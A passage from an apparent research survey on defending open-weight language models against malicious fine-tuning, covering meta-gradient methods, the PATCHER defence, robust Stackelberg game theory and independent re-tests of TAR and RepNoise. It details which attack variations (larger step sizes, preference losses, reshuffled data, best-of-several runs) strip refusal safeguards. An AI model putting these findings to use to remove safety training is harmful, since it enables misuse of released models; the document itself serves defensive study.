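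The two-task example from the previous section shows how a first-order approximation can lead to a worse starting point. The losses were $\frac12(x-1)^2$ and $\frac92(x+1)^2$, and one step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance to the optimum by 0.9 on the first task and by 0.1 on the second. The gradients after fine-tuning are then $0.9(x-1)$ and $0.9(x+1)$. First-order MAML stops where these sum to zero, at $x=0$. Exact MAML multiplies them by a further 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, before adding them, and stops at $x=0.8$. After fine-tuning, the total loss is 0.45 when starting from $x=0$ and 0.16 when starting from $x=0.8$.

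This theorem is about finding a good starting point for a single step of fine-tuning, so it applies to tamper resistance only by analogy. TAR simulates many steps, measures success with a different loss from the attacker's, and is designed to make fine-tuning fail. If the analogy holds, $\sigma$ corresponds to how much the simulated attackers differ. A longer and more varied list of attackers, which a defender needs for other reasons, would then increase the first-order error.

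Fallah and colleagues also propose a way to remove the floor without computing second derivatives. Like SEAM, it compares gradients at slightly shifted weights. For an attack of many steps, a defender would have to make this comparison at every step, working backwards from the end, and would still need the weights from the whole path.

### Short horizons reward the wrong things

Even an exact gradient is of limited use if the simulated attack is too short. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, which looks at methods that tune learning rates (step sizes) automatically. These methods look for the learning rate that gives the lowest loss after a short simulated run, then use it for a much longer one.

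The toy problem was a quadratic loss with 1,000 dimensions, very uneven curvature and noisy gradients. A schedule of learning rates and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) chosen to minimize the loss at step 250 reached a final loss of 4.25. Choosing the best settings for each step separately gave 63.86. In steep directions, noise makes the weights bounce, and a lower learning rate reduces this immediately. But it also nearly stops progress in flat directions, and that progress matters much more in the long run.

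The effect was also large in real networks, where the method chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small when given a 100-step horizon. After 20,000 steps of training on handwritten digit recognition, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule optimized for 100 steps than with one optimized for 20,000.

This result also applies only by analogy, since a defender chooses starting weights rather than learning rates. The bias that Wu and colleagues describe needs both noise and uneven curvature, but a short horizon can mislead a defender even in a quadratic problem without noise.

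Suppose a defender can move the weights a fixed distance away from the harmful optimum and has to choose a direction. The loss left after $K$ steps is proportional to $h(1-\eta h)^{2K}$, which is highest at $\eta h=1/(2K+1)$. The best direction has $\eta h\approx0.008$ for a 64-step attack and $\eta h\approx0.0005$ for a 1,000-step attack. After 64 steps, the first direction leaves the attacker with six times as much loss as the second. After 1,000 steps, it leaves less than a hundred-thousandth as much. A defender who simulates only 64 steps would pick the first direction and would not see that it does far worse against the longer attack.

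### Can a defender just compute the exact gradient?

The main obstacle is the memory needed to store the weights from every step. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compares ways to reduce it. One is to save only about every $\sqrt K$th set of weights, where $K$ is the number of steps, and recompute the rest when needed. For 1,000 steps, this stores around 60 copies of the weights at a time instead of 1,000 and takes about twice the computing time.

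Truncation reduces computation by following the gradient back through only the last few steps. Shaban and colleagues prove that when the lower-level loss is strongly convex, the resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept. In their experiments, truncation often did about as well as the full computation in half the time.

The theorem about truncation doesn't help a defender. A setting such as a regularization constant affects every step of training, so the last few steps contain most of the relevant information. But the released weights affect the attack only through its starting point, so if the backward computation stops before it reaches step zero, the gradient through the attack is exactly zero. Truncation works because long training runs forget their early steps, which makes defence harder, because a defence has to survive that forgetting.

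Exact gradients have nonetheless become much more practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that computes them for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. It repeatedly splits the training run into segments, saves the training state at the start of each and reruns the segments in reverse order. If each segment is split in two, a 1,000-step attack requires roughly 20 saved states and as much computation as running the attack 11 times. Computing one such gradient in each of TAR's 750 rounds would take more than eight million training steps, compared with 48,000 for TAR.

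Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradients for standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. The product formula suggests one way this can happen. If $\eta h=-0.1$ in some direction, 1,000 steps multiply a small change by about $10^{41}$, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

Their remedy is to change the training routine until its outcome varies smoothly with whatever is being optimized, a property they call metasmoothness. This worked well in their own applications. In one, they altered training data to make an image classifier less accurate, which resembles tamper resistance in that one party prepares for another's later training. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier method had lowered it only to 91 percent. But they had chosen the rest of the training setup in advance. A developer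 who releases weights can't make attackers use a metasmooth routine, and a defence optimized against a metasmooth routine may fail against an ordinary one.

A defender could also do without the product by trying many random changes to the release, running the attack after each and keeping the changes that help. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared a method of this kind, called evolution strategies, with several gradient estimators in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Evolution strategies need little memory, but the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which rules them out for the weights of a large language model. With long training runs, none of the methods was good enough to train complex learning rules.

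### PATCHER: one long attack, many updates

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* takes a more modest approach. The paper, from 2026, keeps the first-order gradient but makes the simulated attack much longer, and saves computation by using each attack many times. Its method, PATCHER, trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests. One round works as follows:

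1. Copy the current weights $x$ and train the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract $x$ from the result. The difference, $\delta$, is the attack vector.
3. Discard the copy and train the original for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests, keeping $\delta$ fixed and minimizing
$$\tfrac12\,L_{\text{safe}}(x+\delta)+\tfrac12\,L_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even after someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse when its weights are unmodified. Dropping the second term made attacks even less successful, but training became unstable and could leave the model incoherent.

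PATCHER runs 15 rounds, with a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps. Simulating a new 300-step attack for every defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for a shortened version of TAR. A parallel version, in which the attacker works on a slightly outdated copy of the model, took 1.55 hours and was nearly as effective in most tests.

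### What PATCHER's propositions guarantee

The paper supports this design with two propositions about the error in PATCHER's estimate of the exact gradient. Let $\sigma_{\text{rel}}$ be the size of this error divided by the size of the exact gradient. If $\sigma_{\text{rel}}$ is below 1, a small enough step in the estimated direction still improves the defence.

Let $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ be the number of steps in the simulated and the real attack, with the simulated one no longer than the real one. Let $M_-$ and $M_+$ be upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and let $G$ limit how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Proposition 1 gives

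$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

The second term comes from simulating too few steps. It disappears when the two attacks are equally long, which is the paper's argument for longer simulations. The first term comes from dropping the product of $(I-\eta H)$ factors, so it remains even when the lengths match.

For a long attack, the first term alone makes the bound uninformative. With $\eta M_-=0.01$, as in the quadratic example, the first term equals 20 for a real attack of 2,000 steps. The paper also derives a bound without the small-$\eta$ approximation. When the simulated and real attacks are equally long, that bound is $(1-\eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}-1$, which passes 1 at 69 steps and reaches about 500 million at 2,000. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because an attacker who halves the step size needs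 about twice as many steps to get equally far.

Proposition 2 covers the reuse of the attack vector. If the simulated and real attacks have the same length $T$, using one vector for $k$ defence steps adds about $\eta^2M_-M_+Tk$ to the bound. The paper describes this as a limited effect because it is of second order in $\eta$. But with $T=300$ and $k=1{,}000$, the product $Tk$ is 300,000, and if both curvature limits are 0.01 in units of $1/\eta$, the extra term comes to 30. (The proposition's conditions no longer hold at that point.)

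Both propositions also assume that the simulated and real attackers use plain gradient descent with the same data and step size. The propositions give a reason to expect longer simulations to help, but the evidence that PATCHER works has to come from experiments.

### How well the longer simulation worked

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The standard attack trained all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems. Another model, Qwen3-Max, then scored the answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker. The table shows success rates in percent on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, for harmful training examples from three datasets.

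| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER's simulated attacker trained on examples from BeaverTails. The defence was strong against attacks using new BeaverTails data, but hardly better than ordinary safety training against attacks using Toxic-DPO.

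The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR, because the researchers cut it from 750 rounds to 250 to keep the training budgets similar. For Llama 3 8B, they used TAR's published checkpoint instead. Attacks on that model succeeded 80.8 percent of the time against TAR, 56.4 percent against PATCHER and 90.7 percent against ordinary safety training. On Qwen3-4B, they succeeded 33.1 percent of the time against PATCHER and 56.2 percent against ordinary safety training. PATCHER helped on all three models, but much less of its protection survived on the largest one.

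The improvement did seem to come from longer simulations. PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack had 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. The paper suggests that differences between the simulated attacker's data and the real attacker's start to matter more at that point. Reusing each attack vector for fewer steps also helped. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8 percent at 200 steps per vector, about half the 18.2 percent at 1,000.

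The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on who judges the answers. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, the attacker's success rate across three collections of harmful requests averaged 51 percent against ordinary safety training and 21 percent against PATCHER. When four other models judged the same experiment, the gap shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the rates were 21.6 and 16.9 percent. PATCHER still ranked first under all four. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, which gives some support to the larger gap, but one annotator isn't enough to settle such a big disagreement.

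### Changing the attacker

The researchers also varied the attack in ways that PATCHER hadn't simulated. The next table gives average success rates, in percent, over the same three collections, as judged by Qwen3-Max.

| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Step size doubled | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Step size five times larger | 79.9 | 64.4 |
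| Step size ten times larger | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| General instructions instead of maths problems | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Harmful examples last | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| Preference loss before ordinary fine-tuning, two settings | 46.8 and 40.7 | 44.6 and 42.1 |

Doubling the step size more than doubled the attacker's success against PATCHER. This fits the quadratic example, where a larger step has the same effect as a longer attack. But when the researchers varied the number of steps and kept the data and step size fixed, PATCHER kept its lead over the other defences. The total distance trained may therefore matter less than whether the attack follows a path like the simulated ones. Large steps probably move the weights into regions that the attack vectors never covered.

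The results also depended on the choice of optimizer. Attacks on PATCHER succeeded 4.0 percent of the time with one alternative and 44.9 percent with another. The 4.0 percent figure is weak evidence for the defence, since attacks on a model with ordinary safety training succeeded only 7.1 percent of the time with the same optimizer.

The preference loss trains the model to favour harmful answers over refusals, so it directly lowers the probability of refusing. PATCHER's simulated attacker only raised the probability of harmful answers. When an attacker used the preference loss, the probability of refusing fell sharply after about 500 steps, and PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training.

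PATCHER's side effects were milder than those of TAR's refusal version. The defended model could still learn maths from fine-tuning, and it was harder to misuse through prompts alone. One automated search for prompts that get past refusals succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for a model with ordinary safety training.

The paper proposes adding simulated attackers with other losses, optimizers and step sizes. Reuse keeps the extra compute fairly low, since one more 300-step attack in each of the 15 rounds adds only 4,500 steps. The defender still has to decide which attackers to add.

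## What happens in theory when the attacker is not the one anticipated?

However many attackers a defender simulates, the real one may want something else, use an attack that nobody simulated, have a larger budget or choose badly. The game with a jump can show how much the defender loses by being wrong about each of these. Misuse gives the attacker a payoff of $6-8x$ and the defender a loss of $10+4x$, while abstaining gives the attacker a payoff of 2 and the defender a loss of $2+4x$. Suppose the defender sets $x=0.51$, just past the point where the attacker is indifferent, and expects to lose 4.04.

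| What the defender got wrong | What misuse really pays | Loss at $x=0.51$ | Defence that deters | Loss with that defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6-8x$ | 4.04 | above 0.5 | about 4 |
| Goal: misuse is worth 7 to the attacker, not 6 | $7-8x$ | 12.04 | above 0.625 | about 4.5 |
| Budget: training costs the attacker 20 percent less | $6-6.4x$ | 12.04 | above 0.625 | about 4.5 |
| Actions: another attack gets around most of the defence | $6-2x$ | 12.04 | none | – |
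| Optimization: the attacker may settle for 0.8 less than the best payoff | $6-8x$ | up to 12.04 | above 0.6 | about 4.4 |

Each mistake can triple the defender's loss. Planning for the wrong goal, the larger budget or the careless attacker would have added at most about half a unit to the loss. But if misuse is worth more than 10 to the attacker, even $x=1$ doesn't deter the attacker, and the defender's best choice is no defence, with a loss of 10.

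A mistake about the attacker's budget also tends to get worse with time. The defence adds $8x$ to the attacker's costs, and a developer can't strengthen weights that are already public. If the price of training fell by 20 percent a year, even the full defence would stop deterring the attacker after about three years.

*A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes data uncertainty from decision uncertainty. Data uncertainty means that the leader (here, the defender) has inaccurate numbers for the problem the follower (the attacker) is solving, such as the value of misuse or the price of training. Decision uncertainty means that the numbers are right but the follower doesn't respond as the theory predicts. The follower may choose a response that isn't quite optimal, observe the leader's decision imperfectly, or use a rule of thumb that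 the leader doesn't know. An attack the defender has never thought of is harder to classify, because the bilevel model doesn't include it at all.

### Why the best commitment is so exposed

In the game, the defender gives up usefulness only until the attacker stops attacking, so the best choice is right next to the point of indifference. The proof of the pure-or-unstable theorem by Bulinski and colleagues shows why this is typical of finite games. (According to the theorem, the best commitment in almost every finite game is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.)

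The leader's possible lotteries fall into regions, one for each response the follower might make. Each region has flat sides, and the leader's payoff is linear inside it, so the best lottery is at a corner. If that corner is a genuine lottery and the optimum is unique, it also belongs to a neighbouring region, so the follower has two equally good responses there. When the leader's payoffs are random, those two responses almost never give the leader the same payoff.

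Bulinski and colleagues prove that the difference is also unlikely to be tiny, but their bound contains a constant that depends on the number of corners. That number can grow very quickly with the number of actions, so the bound is less informative for large games.

In this theorem, a pure commitment (a single definite choice) is safe only if the follower's payoffs are random too. If those payoffs contain built-in ties, a pure commitment can also be unstable. Bulinski and colleagues discuss followers who care only whether their payoff passes a threshold, and some attackers are probably like this. An attacker satisfied with any model that answers 60 percent of harmful requests has no reason to prefer one successful attack to another, even if one does far more harm.

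How much such ties matter depends on the game. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied a defender who hides decoys in a computer network of 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities. The optimal commitment left the attacker indifferent between five targets. The usual calculation, which assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, put the defender's payoff at −76.92, but against attackers who split ties evenly the defender got about −77.4. With an older version of the vulnerability scoring system, nine targets were tied, and the defender got about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

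Rahman and colleagues model the attacker with a quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. The probability of choosing option $j$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda U_j}$, where $U_j$ is its payoff and a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. Options with equal payoffs are equally likely at every $\lambda$. The attacker's options tie at $x=0.5$ in the game above, so even an almost perfect attacker misuses the model half the time. The defender then loses 8 on average, instead of the 4 it would lose if the attacker broke ties in its favor.

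The leader can move slightly away from the tie, which is the standard reply, but a slight move is enough only if the attacker is very precise, because the distance needed is proportional to $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$, an attacker facing $x=0.51$ still chooses misuse 40 percent of the time, and the defender loses 7.25. The defender's best choice against this attacker is $x\approx0.61$, which reduces the loss to about 4.54.

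An imperfect attacker isn't necessarily easier to defend against. In an eight-machine version of the network, the defender's best achievable payoff was −48.94 against a perfect attacker and −47.34 against a nearly random one, but −51.19 against one in between.

### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

Instead of modelling the attacker's mistakes, a defender can plan for the worst response within some distance of the best one. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, worked out the theory for finite games. If $u_f(x,j)$ is the follower's payoff from response $j$ to commitment $x$, the responses to plan for are

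$$\mathrm{BR}_\delta(x)=\Big\{\,j:\;u_f(x,j)>\max_{j'}u_f(x,j')-\delta\,\Big\}.$$

These are all the responses whose payoff to the follower is less than $\delta$ below that of the best response. The leader then picks the commitment with the best worst-case outcome over this set. The strict inequality guarantees that such a commitment exists. If the set also included responses exactly $\delta$ below the best, the leader might want the smallest margin above $\delta$, which does not exist. In the game, $x=0.6$ is enough against attackers who will give up any amount less than 0.8, but an attacker who will give up exactly 0.8 requires a slightly stronger defence.

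The cost of this robustness depends on how strongly the leader can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap $\Delta$ as the largest number such that, for every response, the leader has some commitment that makes it better than all others by at least $\Delta$. They prove that if both players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta<\Delta$, then

$$u_{\text{robust}}(\delta)\;\ge\;u_{\text{strong}}-\frac{\delta}{\Delta},$$

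where $u_{\text{strong}}$ is the leader's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and $u_{\text{robust}}(\delta)$ is the payoff that the leader can guarantee against followers within $\delta$ of their best.

The proof constructs a suitable commitment by mixing two others. The first is the ordinary optimum, under which the follower weakly prefers the response that the leader wants. The second makes that response better for the follower than any other by $\Delta$. Playing the first with probability $1-\delta/\Delta$ and the second with probability $\delta/\Delta$ makes the desired response better by at least $\delta$, and the leader keeps at least a share $1-\delta/\Delta$ of the original payoff.

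In the game with a jump, the inducibility gap is 4, because misuse beats abstaining by 4 at $x=0$ and abstaining beats misuse by 4 at $x=1$. For $\delta=0.8$, the proof puts 80 percent weight on $x=0.5$ and 20 percent on $x=1$, which averages to $x=0.6$. The defender's losses range from 2 to 14, so the theorem bounds the extra loss at 2.4, though the actual extra loss is 0.4.

Once $\delta$ passes $\Delta$, the leader's payoff can fall suddenly. In this example, the defender can deter attackers willing to give up less than 4, while losing at most 6. Against attackers willing to give up more, no defence is reliable, and the maximum loss the defender can guarantee jumps to 10. It stays at 10 for every larger $\delta$, because a defender with $x=0$ never loses more than that.

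The same margin covers some mistakes about the follower's goals. If each payoff the leader assumes for the follower is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, then under the assumed payoffs, the follower's true best response is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best response. The leader can therefore plan for $\delta=2\epsilon$ without knowing which payoffs are wrong. If both of the attacker's payoffs could be off by 1, the margin should be 2, which requires $x$ to be about 0.75 and raises the loss to 5. A defender who knows that only the payoff from misuse is uncertain needs an $x$ of about 0.625 and loses 4.5.

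Gan and colleagues prove that finding a robust commitment within $1/(2n)$ of the optimum is NP-hard, where $n$ is the number of responses. They also give a method for a fixed accuracy whose running time grows only a little faster than polynomially, but it is mostly of theoretical interest. With 100 leader actions, 50 responses and an accuracy of 0.1, it would have to search around each of more than $10^{80}$ candidate lotteries. But if $\delta$ is well below $\Delta$, the simple construction in the proof is close to optimal and takes little computation.

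### Followers who see only a sample

Even a follower who chooses without error may not know exactly what the leader is doing. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) analyses a follower who estimates the leader's probabilities from a finite number of observed plays. In one of its examples, the leader plays the first of two actions with probability $p$. The leader's payoff is $p$ if the follower thinks $p$ is at most one half, and $-p$ otherwise.

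The best commitment is $p=1/2$, for a payoff of 0.5. But a follower who estimates $p$ from a sample will get a number above one half about half the time, so the leader's average payoff is close to zero. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the estimate is still about as likely to be too high as too low. Muthukumar and Sahai prove a similar result for all games in which the leader has two actions, the best commitment is mixed, and the leader's payoff jumps at that commitment. In these games, the leader's payoff does not approach the theoretical value as the sample grows.

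They have the leader choose a strategy inside the follower's best-response region instead of at its edge. If the leader in the example chooses $p=0.4$ and the follower watches 100 plays, the follower's estimate of $p$ exceeds one half less than 2 percent of the time, and the leader gets about 0.39 on average. In general, the leader can move closer to the edge as the sample grows, and the shortfall shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of plays, provided that number is large compared with the number of actions the leader can mix.

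### One published set of weights

All of these theorems assume finite lists of actions and a leader who can commit to choosing an action at random according to set probabilities. A developer who publishes one set of weights is in a different position, which has one advantage and one disadvantage.

It helps that the attacker has an exact copy of the weights. Muthukumar and Sahai note that the observation problem disappears when the best commitment is pure. Attackers can still misjudge how strong the defence is, since they have to find out by trying. In the game, misjudging $x$ by up to 0.1 has the same effect as misjudging the payoff from misuse by up to 0.8, so a margin that covers one also covers the other. Some of these mistakes would be harmless in practice, such as when an attacker starts because the defence looks weak but runs out of money before the model becomes dangerous.

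The disadvantage is that the bound $\delta/\Delta$ no longer applies, because its proof mixes two commitments. Suppose a developer has only two checkpoints. With the first, the attacker prefers abstaining by 0.1 and the developer loses 4. With the second, the attacker prefers abstaining by 3 and the developer loses 9. To get a margin of 0.2 with a hidden lottery, the developer could use the second checkpoint about 3 percent of the time, for an average loss of 4.17. If the attacker can see which checkpoint it is, the developer has to use the second one and lose 9. (The game above avoids this problem because $x$ can take any value between 0 and 1 and all payoffs are linear in it.)

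The leader can still plan for near-optimal responses. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) defines this approach for continuous problems in which the leader makes one definite choice. The leader's constraints must hold for every response that comes within $\delta$ of the follower's best. In the paper's example, the leader wants $x\ge0$ to be as small as possible but needs the follower's choice $y$ to be at least $1-x/10$. The follower wants $y$ to be as large as possible, up to $1+x/10$. If the follower optimizes exactly, $x=0$ is enough. If the follower may stop 0.1 short, $y$ could be as low as $0.9+x/10$, and the leader has to raise $x$ to 0.5.

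Besançon and colleagues also define the largest $\delta$ for which the leader has any workable choice. In the game with a jump, if the defender must prevent all misuse, this value is 4. Above that, the defender needs a different defence or has to accept some misuse.

A developer could also check how exposed a particular release is. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) measures the difference between the leader's best and worst outcomes over all responses within $\epsilon$ of the follower's optimum. With $x=0.6$, this difference is zero for $\epsilon$ below 0.8 and then jumps to 8. The measure is well defined for continuous objectives if both players choose from closed and bounded sets, and it doesn't require lotteries.

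For a language model, it would be very hard to compute, because the developer would have to find the most harmful weights among all those that the attacker considers almost as good as the best. Two sets of weights can have nearly the same training loss and differ a lot in harm, so a small $\delta$ doesn't imply a small range of outcomes. The theory also doesn't determine how large $\delta$ should be for a real attacker.

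### Margins, worst cases and priors

Besides using a fixed margin, a defender who is unsure about the attacker's goal could plan for the worst attacker in some set, or assign probabilities to different types of attacker and minimize the average loss. Suppose misuse is worth 6 to the attacker with probability 0.90, 7 with probability 0.08 and 11 with probability 0.02. The table compares the approaches, ignoring the tiny amounts needed to break ties.

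| Approach | $x$ | Loss if worth 6 | Loss if worth 7 | Loss if worth 11 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 6 only | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4.80 |
| Margin of 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 5.20 |
| Minimize the average | 0.625 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.66 |
| Worst case over all three | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The margin of 0.8 does worse on average than no margin, since it makes the model less useful but is too small to deter the next type of attacker. Planning for the worst case does even worse. No defence deters an attacker to whom misuse is worth 11, so the worst-case approach chooses no defence and fails to deter the 98 percent of attackers who could have been deterred. How well this approach does depends on which attackers the defender includes in the set. If the defender leaves this attacker out, it gives $x=0.625$, the same as minimizing the average.

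The set also has to include goals that lie between the obvious ones. Suppose one attacker values three attacks at 10, 0 and 6, another values them at 0, 10 and 6, and only the third attack does harm. Neither attacker would choose the third attack, but one whose values are halfway between theirs, at 5, 5 and 6, would. In ordinary robust optimization, planning for a list of cases typically covers everything between them. Beck and colleagues point out that this fails in bilevel problems, so a defence that deters two very different attackers may not deter one who resembles both.

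Uncertainty about the attacker's goal can make the worst case harder to compute. *The Stochastic Bilevel Continuous Knapsack Problem with Uncertain Follower's Objective* (2021) summarizes results for a simple bilevel problem in which the leader sets the size of a knapsack and the follower fills it with the items they like best. The leader can compute the worst case efficiently if the follower's preferences come from an explicit list, or if the value of each item lies in its own interval. The problem is NP-hard if there is a limit on the values' total deviation, or if the possible values form an ellipsoid. In the hard cases that Beck and colleagues describe, even evaluating a single decision by the leader is NP-hard. A developer who faces a large set of possible attacker goals might therefore be unable to tell how good a finished defence is.

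Assigning probabilities to possible attackers keeps one extreme attacker from determining the whole defense. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) gives a six-node network example in which the average attack success rate was 0.80 against a defender who planned for one assumed attacker and 0.60 against a defender who averaged over a range of attackers. Finding the best randomized defense is NP-hard when there are several attacker types, but a developer with a short list of checkpoints can compare their average results across those types.

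However, the probabilities are mostly guesswork. In the game, if misuse can only be worth 6 or 7, the stronger defence is better as soon as the probability of 7 exceeds one in sixteen. A developer is unlikely to estimate that probability precisely, but doesn't have to, because overestimating it loses half a unit and underestimating it can lose 7.5. With distributionally robust methods, which *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) lists among the existing remedies, the developer plans for the worst probabilities within a plausible range. If the probability of 7 could be anywhere between 1 and 10 percent, a developer using such a method would choose the stronger defence.

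Planning for a noisy attacker provides a less strict safety margin. In the four network games that Rahman and colleagues studied, this approach gave the defender a payoff 0.4 to 2.4 points lower than the ordinary calculation predicted. They then tested one such commitment in the larger network against 18 kinds of attacker, most of whom did not behave as the model assumed or had a different $\lambda$. It did better than the ordinary commitment against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four. Those four singled out, at least part of the time, the response that the ordinary calculation predicted. The test was limited to attackers who chose from the same list of targets.

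Several attackers who affect each other's choices create a further problem. Suppose misuse is worth 6 to a group acting alone and 7 to each of two groups that share the work. At $x=0.6$, a group acting alone would get 1.2 and so abstain, but each of two groups working together would get 2.2. Both groups attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* that a leader who assumes the favourable equilibrium risks disaster. Their leader instead plans for the worst approximate equilibrium. Allowing the followers arbitrarily small errors can leave the leader strictly worse off than the worst exact equilibrium would.

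### Attacks that nobody listed

None of these remedies covers an attack outside the modelled set. A margin of $\delta$ protects against poor choices among the known attacks, a worst case is the maximum over those attacks, and a prior assigns probability zero to any attack left out. For example, a margin helps little against the attack in the opening table with payoff $6-2x$. Moving from $x=0.5$ to $x=0.625$ lowers that payoff only from 5 to 4.75, and the attacker still prefers the attack to abstaining. The defender's loss rises from 12 to 12.5.

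The defender could add a pessimistic placeholder for unknown attacks, but this raises the same difficulty as the attacker to whom misuse is worth 11. If the defence has no effect on the placeholder, the worst-case answer is always $x=0$. To get a useful answer, the defender has to assume some limit on even unknown attacks, for example that they all use gradient descent or all require at least a certain amount of resources. The guarantee then depends on that assumption.

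An attacker with a larger budget than anticipated is a special case of this problem, since the extra budget adds possible attacks without removing any. This case is easier to plan for because the developer knows what kind of attack to add. A developer can simulate 1,000 steps instead of 500, but simulating more steps with one optimizer does not cover attacks that use a different one.

### When the attacker's goal doesn't matter

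In a zero-sum game, a defender who is wrong about the attacker's goal won't lose more than they planned for, because they planned for the largest loss that any available attack can cause. An attacker with a different goal still has to choose one of those attacks. For the same reason, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable, as Bulinski and colleagues note.

Poor observation by the follower can even help the leader. In a zero-sum example from Muthukumar and Sahai, the leader can guarantee a payoff of 0.5 against a follower who knows the exact probabilities the leader has committed to, but earns 0.75 on average with the same commitment against a follower who has seen only one play.

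This protection can mean a larger loss when the attacker is the one anticipated. In the game with a jump, a defender who assumes the game is zero-sum chooses $x=0$ and never loses more than 10. A defender who relies on an assumption about the attacker's goal chooses $x=0.51$, losing 4.04 if the assumption is right and 12.04 if it is wrong. Relying on the assumption is better on average if its chance of being right is above about one quarter. A developer who cares mainly about the worst outcome may still prefer the zero-sum calculation.

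Tampering is close to zero-sum when the attacker wants exactly the harm the defender fears and will spend the whole budget to get it. A well-funded saboteur might fit this description, but most attackers probably don't, because they also care about cost or want a capable model for purposes the defender doesn't mind.

A defender can do the zero-sum calculation without believing that real attackers have zero-sum goals. For example, the recovery time defined in the first section is the smallest number of steps that any protocol in a family needs to reach a given level of harmful performance. An attacker with a different goal who uses one of these protocols can't reach that level any sooner, so a valid lower bound on recovery time doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. The bound does depend on which protocols are in the family, and leaving out a single optimizer can make it false.

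## How do trained defences fare against attackers they did not simulate?

Trained defences mostly do badly against attackers they did not simulate. They have no proven lower bound on recovery time, so researchers can only learn how well they hold up by attacking them. Several groups have done this since 2025. Changing the order of the training data was sometimes enough to defeat a defence, and no defence reliably kept a model both safe and useful.

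### The same attack, run again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported the first independent re-test, which examined TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising*, pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. The developers of both methods had released their defended models and code, so the testers could attack the originals rather than copies. The first TAR paper had reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

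The testers first changed only the order of the attacker's data. The RepNoise code didn't shuffle the data, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. The testers turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most successful run left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

A re-test of TAR repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper. In that paper, two reportedly failed completely, and the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45 percent. In the re-test, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the model without a defence.

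The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate as single results. But an attacker can do many runs and keep the best one. If one random order in five breaks a defence, an attacker who tries ten orders has an 89 percent chance of breaking it.

Averaging over different attacks hides the few that succeed. The first TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, of which 20 used the same dataset with different settings and only two used the parameter-efficient fine-tuning that defeated the defence. If 26 attacks end at 28 percent accuracy and two at 65 percent, the average is below 31 percent. Adding more attacks that fail would lower it further without any change to the defence.

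The re-tests lasted 1,000 steps, so they refute TAR's original claim but not necessarily the narrower one that Tamirisa and colleagues made later.

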